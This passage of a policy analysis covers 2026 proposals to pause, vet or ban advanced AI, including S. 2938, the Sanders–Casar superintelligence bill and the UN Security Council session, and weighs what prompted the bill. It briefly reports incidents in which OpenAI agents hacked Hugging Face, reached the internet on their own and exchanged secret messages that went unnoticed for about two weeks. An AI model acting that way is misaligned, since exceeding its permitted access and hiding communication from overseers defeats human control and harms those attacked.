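Senator Josh Hawley, who had asked about the pause letter at the 2023 hearing, wanted compulsory testing. His bill, S. 2938, would set up a programme in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Developers would have to take part and hand over internal material such as code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for violations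 at $1 million a day or more. A company that defied the law for a year would owe a minimum of $365 million, less than the half-billion dollars one of OpenAI's large training runs reportedly cost in 2024. Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, three weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence, so the statement can't have prompted it.

By August 2026, the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) counts it among the plans that would in effect slow the field, along with Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body to test models from the whole industry.

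Vetting would probably slow the field less than Siegler suggests. Suppose a company releases a new model every 90 days and officials take 30 days to examine each one. Every model then reaches the public 30 days later, but if the company keeps training in the meantime, releases still come 90 days apart. The company could also use the model for its own research while officials examined it. Vetting would slow development itself only if officials sometimes refused a model, or if developers held back the next one because they expected a refusal.

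| Proposal | What it would require | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 (Sanders and Casar) | Stop work on advanced AI; later, obtain a charter | Yes, at once |
| S. 4214 (Sanders) | Build no new AI data centres | Yes, but only as existing ones fill up |
| S. 2938 (Hawley) | Take part in federal testing and disclose internal material | A little, if preparing for tests takes staff from other work |
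| White House vetting | Let officials examine models before wide release | Mostly releases, not training |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nothing; the guidelines are voluntary | No |

Some people who shared Sanders's fears preferred a weaker measure. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for pushing Congress to act but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, rejected the idea entirely, calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices.

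Casar had moved to a narrower target by November. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. He later said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes.

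A skinny bill would need more careful drafting than the large one. Reason points out that S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. The bill bans the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and people could argue over whether METR's doubling counts as "greatly".

### The United Nations in September

President Trump spoke to the UN General Assembly on 22 September and again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He presented AI as a race with China that the United States was winning "by a lot". He also said he would call the technology "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. Sanders and Casar had already used "superintelligence" in the title of a ban, but Trump used it as a general name for AI and for the prize in a race.

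France convened the Security Council session the next day. The council heard from Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for the risks of misuse and loss of control, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about them.

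These are rules for continuing safely, much like those governments discussed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Both men said their companies would slow down when safety required it, and Altman added that OpenAI had done so before. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their chiefs first called for pacing.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, answered that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global bodies to constrain it. The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States can veto them, so the council could not impose a binding limit on AI while the administration held this position.

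China's ambassador, Fu Cong, raised a different objection. He said that countries should be free to choose whatever AI technology they liked, and warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced others to take sides. He also urged countries to promote open-source models, as China does. This position leaves room to discuss safety, but it would make a pause hard to enforce. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep and improve a copy, and no government can recall every copy.

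The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the executives' warnings as a reason to act. He promised that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its leadership of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and would seek a single set of global safety standards. Two days before the session, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). On the same day, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

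China's president, Xi Jinping, was making a state visit to Washington that week. Sanders called on Trump to cooperate with Xi in limiting AI, and wanted the two countries to ban superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Aguirre, writing on 24 September, listed no US-Chinese understanding among the week's developments, but it was too early to rule one out. Trump and Fu had taken positions that made a joint pause unlikely. Inspections would be easier to reconcile with those positions, because a country can let inspectors in without slowing its AI development.

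### What was binding by December

By early December 2026 no federal law required an American company to pause or slow down, or even to submit a frontier model for testing. Trump's June order had left federal oversight voluntary. S. 5493 faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, along with every other bill this Congress hasn't passed, and Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it.

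The rules in force did not come from the calls for a pause. The EU could fine developers of general-purpose models, and California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In September Governor Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. These rules could cause difficulties for a careless company, but a company that followed them could train a model of any size.

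### What prompted the bill

Sanders and Casar gave their reasons in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September. They first cited the summer's incidents, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also quoted promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop if their models outgrew their safeguards, and said the bill would hold the companies to those promises. They did not name any open letter.

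Sanders had already asked for a slowdown in February, so the incidents can't explain why he wanted one, but they fit the change in his target much better. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, his Wall Street Journal article that spring, summarises what AI kills, starting with jobs, equality, connection and democracy and ending with "maybe the human race". His remedy at the time was to stop building data centres. By 10 August he was asking companies to pause development, and by September he wanted to ban a kind of AI. The employees' July statement could also have influenced him, and he used it in his August letter, but the September announcement describes the escaped agents at length and doesn't mention the employees. It seems about as likely as not that he would have introduced no such bill before the elections without the incidents.

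Sanders published the text less than six weeks before those elections. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quoted him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." Progressives also saw the ban as a priority for anyone seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. A bill with little chance of passing can still give candidates a position to adopt, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that Sanders believed there was an audience that wanted much more aggressive policy. The elections explain why the bill came out in September, but they explain less well why Sanders chose superintelligence, because data centres and jobs were easier subjects to campaign on.

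The Future of Life Institute's two calls are a possible source for that choice. A prior of 10% that they were necessary for the bill seems fair. The chance that Sanders would quote both in an earlier bill might be 80% if they were necessary. It might still be 30% if they weren't, since anyone looking for experts who support a moratorium will soon find the 2023 letter. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The September announcement doesn't mention the calls, and the chance of that is perhaps 40% if they were necessary and 80% if they weren't, a ratio of 0.5. Together these raise the probability only slightly, to about 13%.

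The October 2025 statement is more likely to have shaped the bill. Sanders quoted its demand for a prohibition in March and proposed one in September. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that he would have asked only for a pause without the statement. But "superintelligence" was a common word in Washington by then, and Sanders had also discussed the danger with Geoffrey Hinton, who could have suggested a ban.

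The 2023 letter probably contributed less directly. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the data centre moratorium in March, his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited the letter alongside recent remarks by company heads. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined in, and Amodei had said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Sanders could use the letter to present a moratorium as something people in the industry had wanted for three years. But his bills dropped the condition that others join in, and would make the United States go first.

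Amodei's essay of 12 September cannot have been the bill's origin, because it came out nine days after the bill was announced. Much of the visible lobbying also came after the announcement. Sanders spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute lists as one of its projects, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill when its text came out. The essay and the lobbying could still have influenced the wording, because the bill's definition of superintelligence moved closer to the institute's between 3 and 23 September. Drafts or emails from those three weeks might show who asked for the change.
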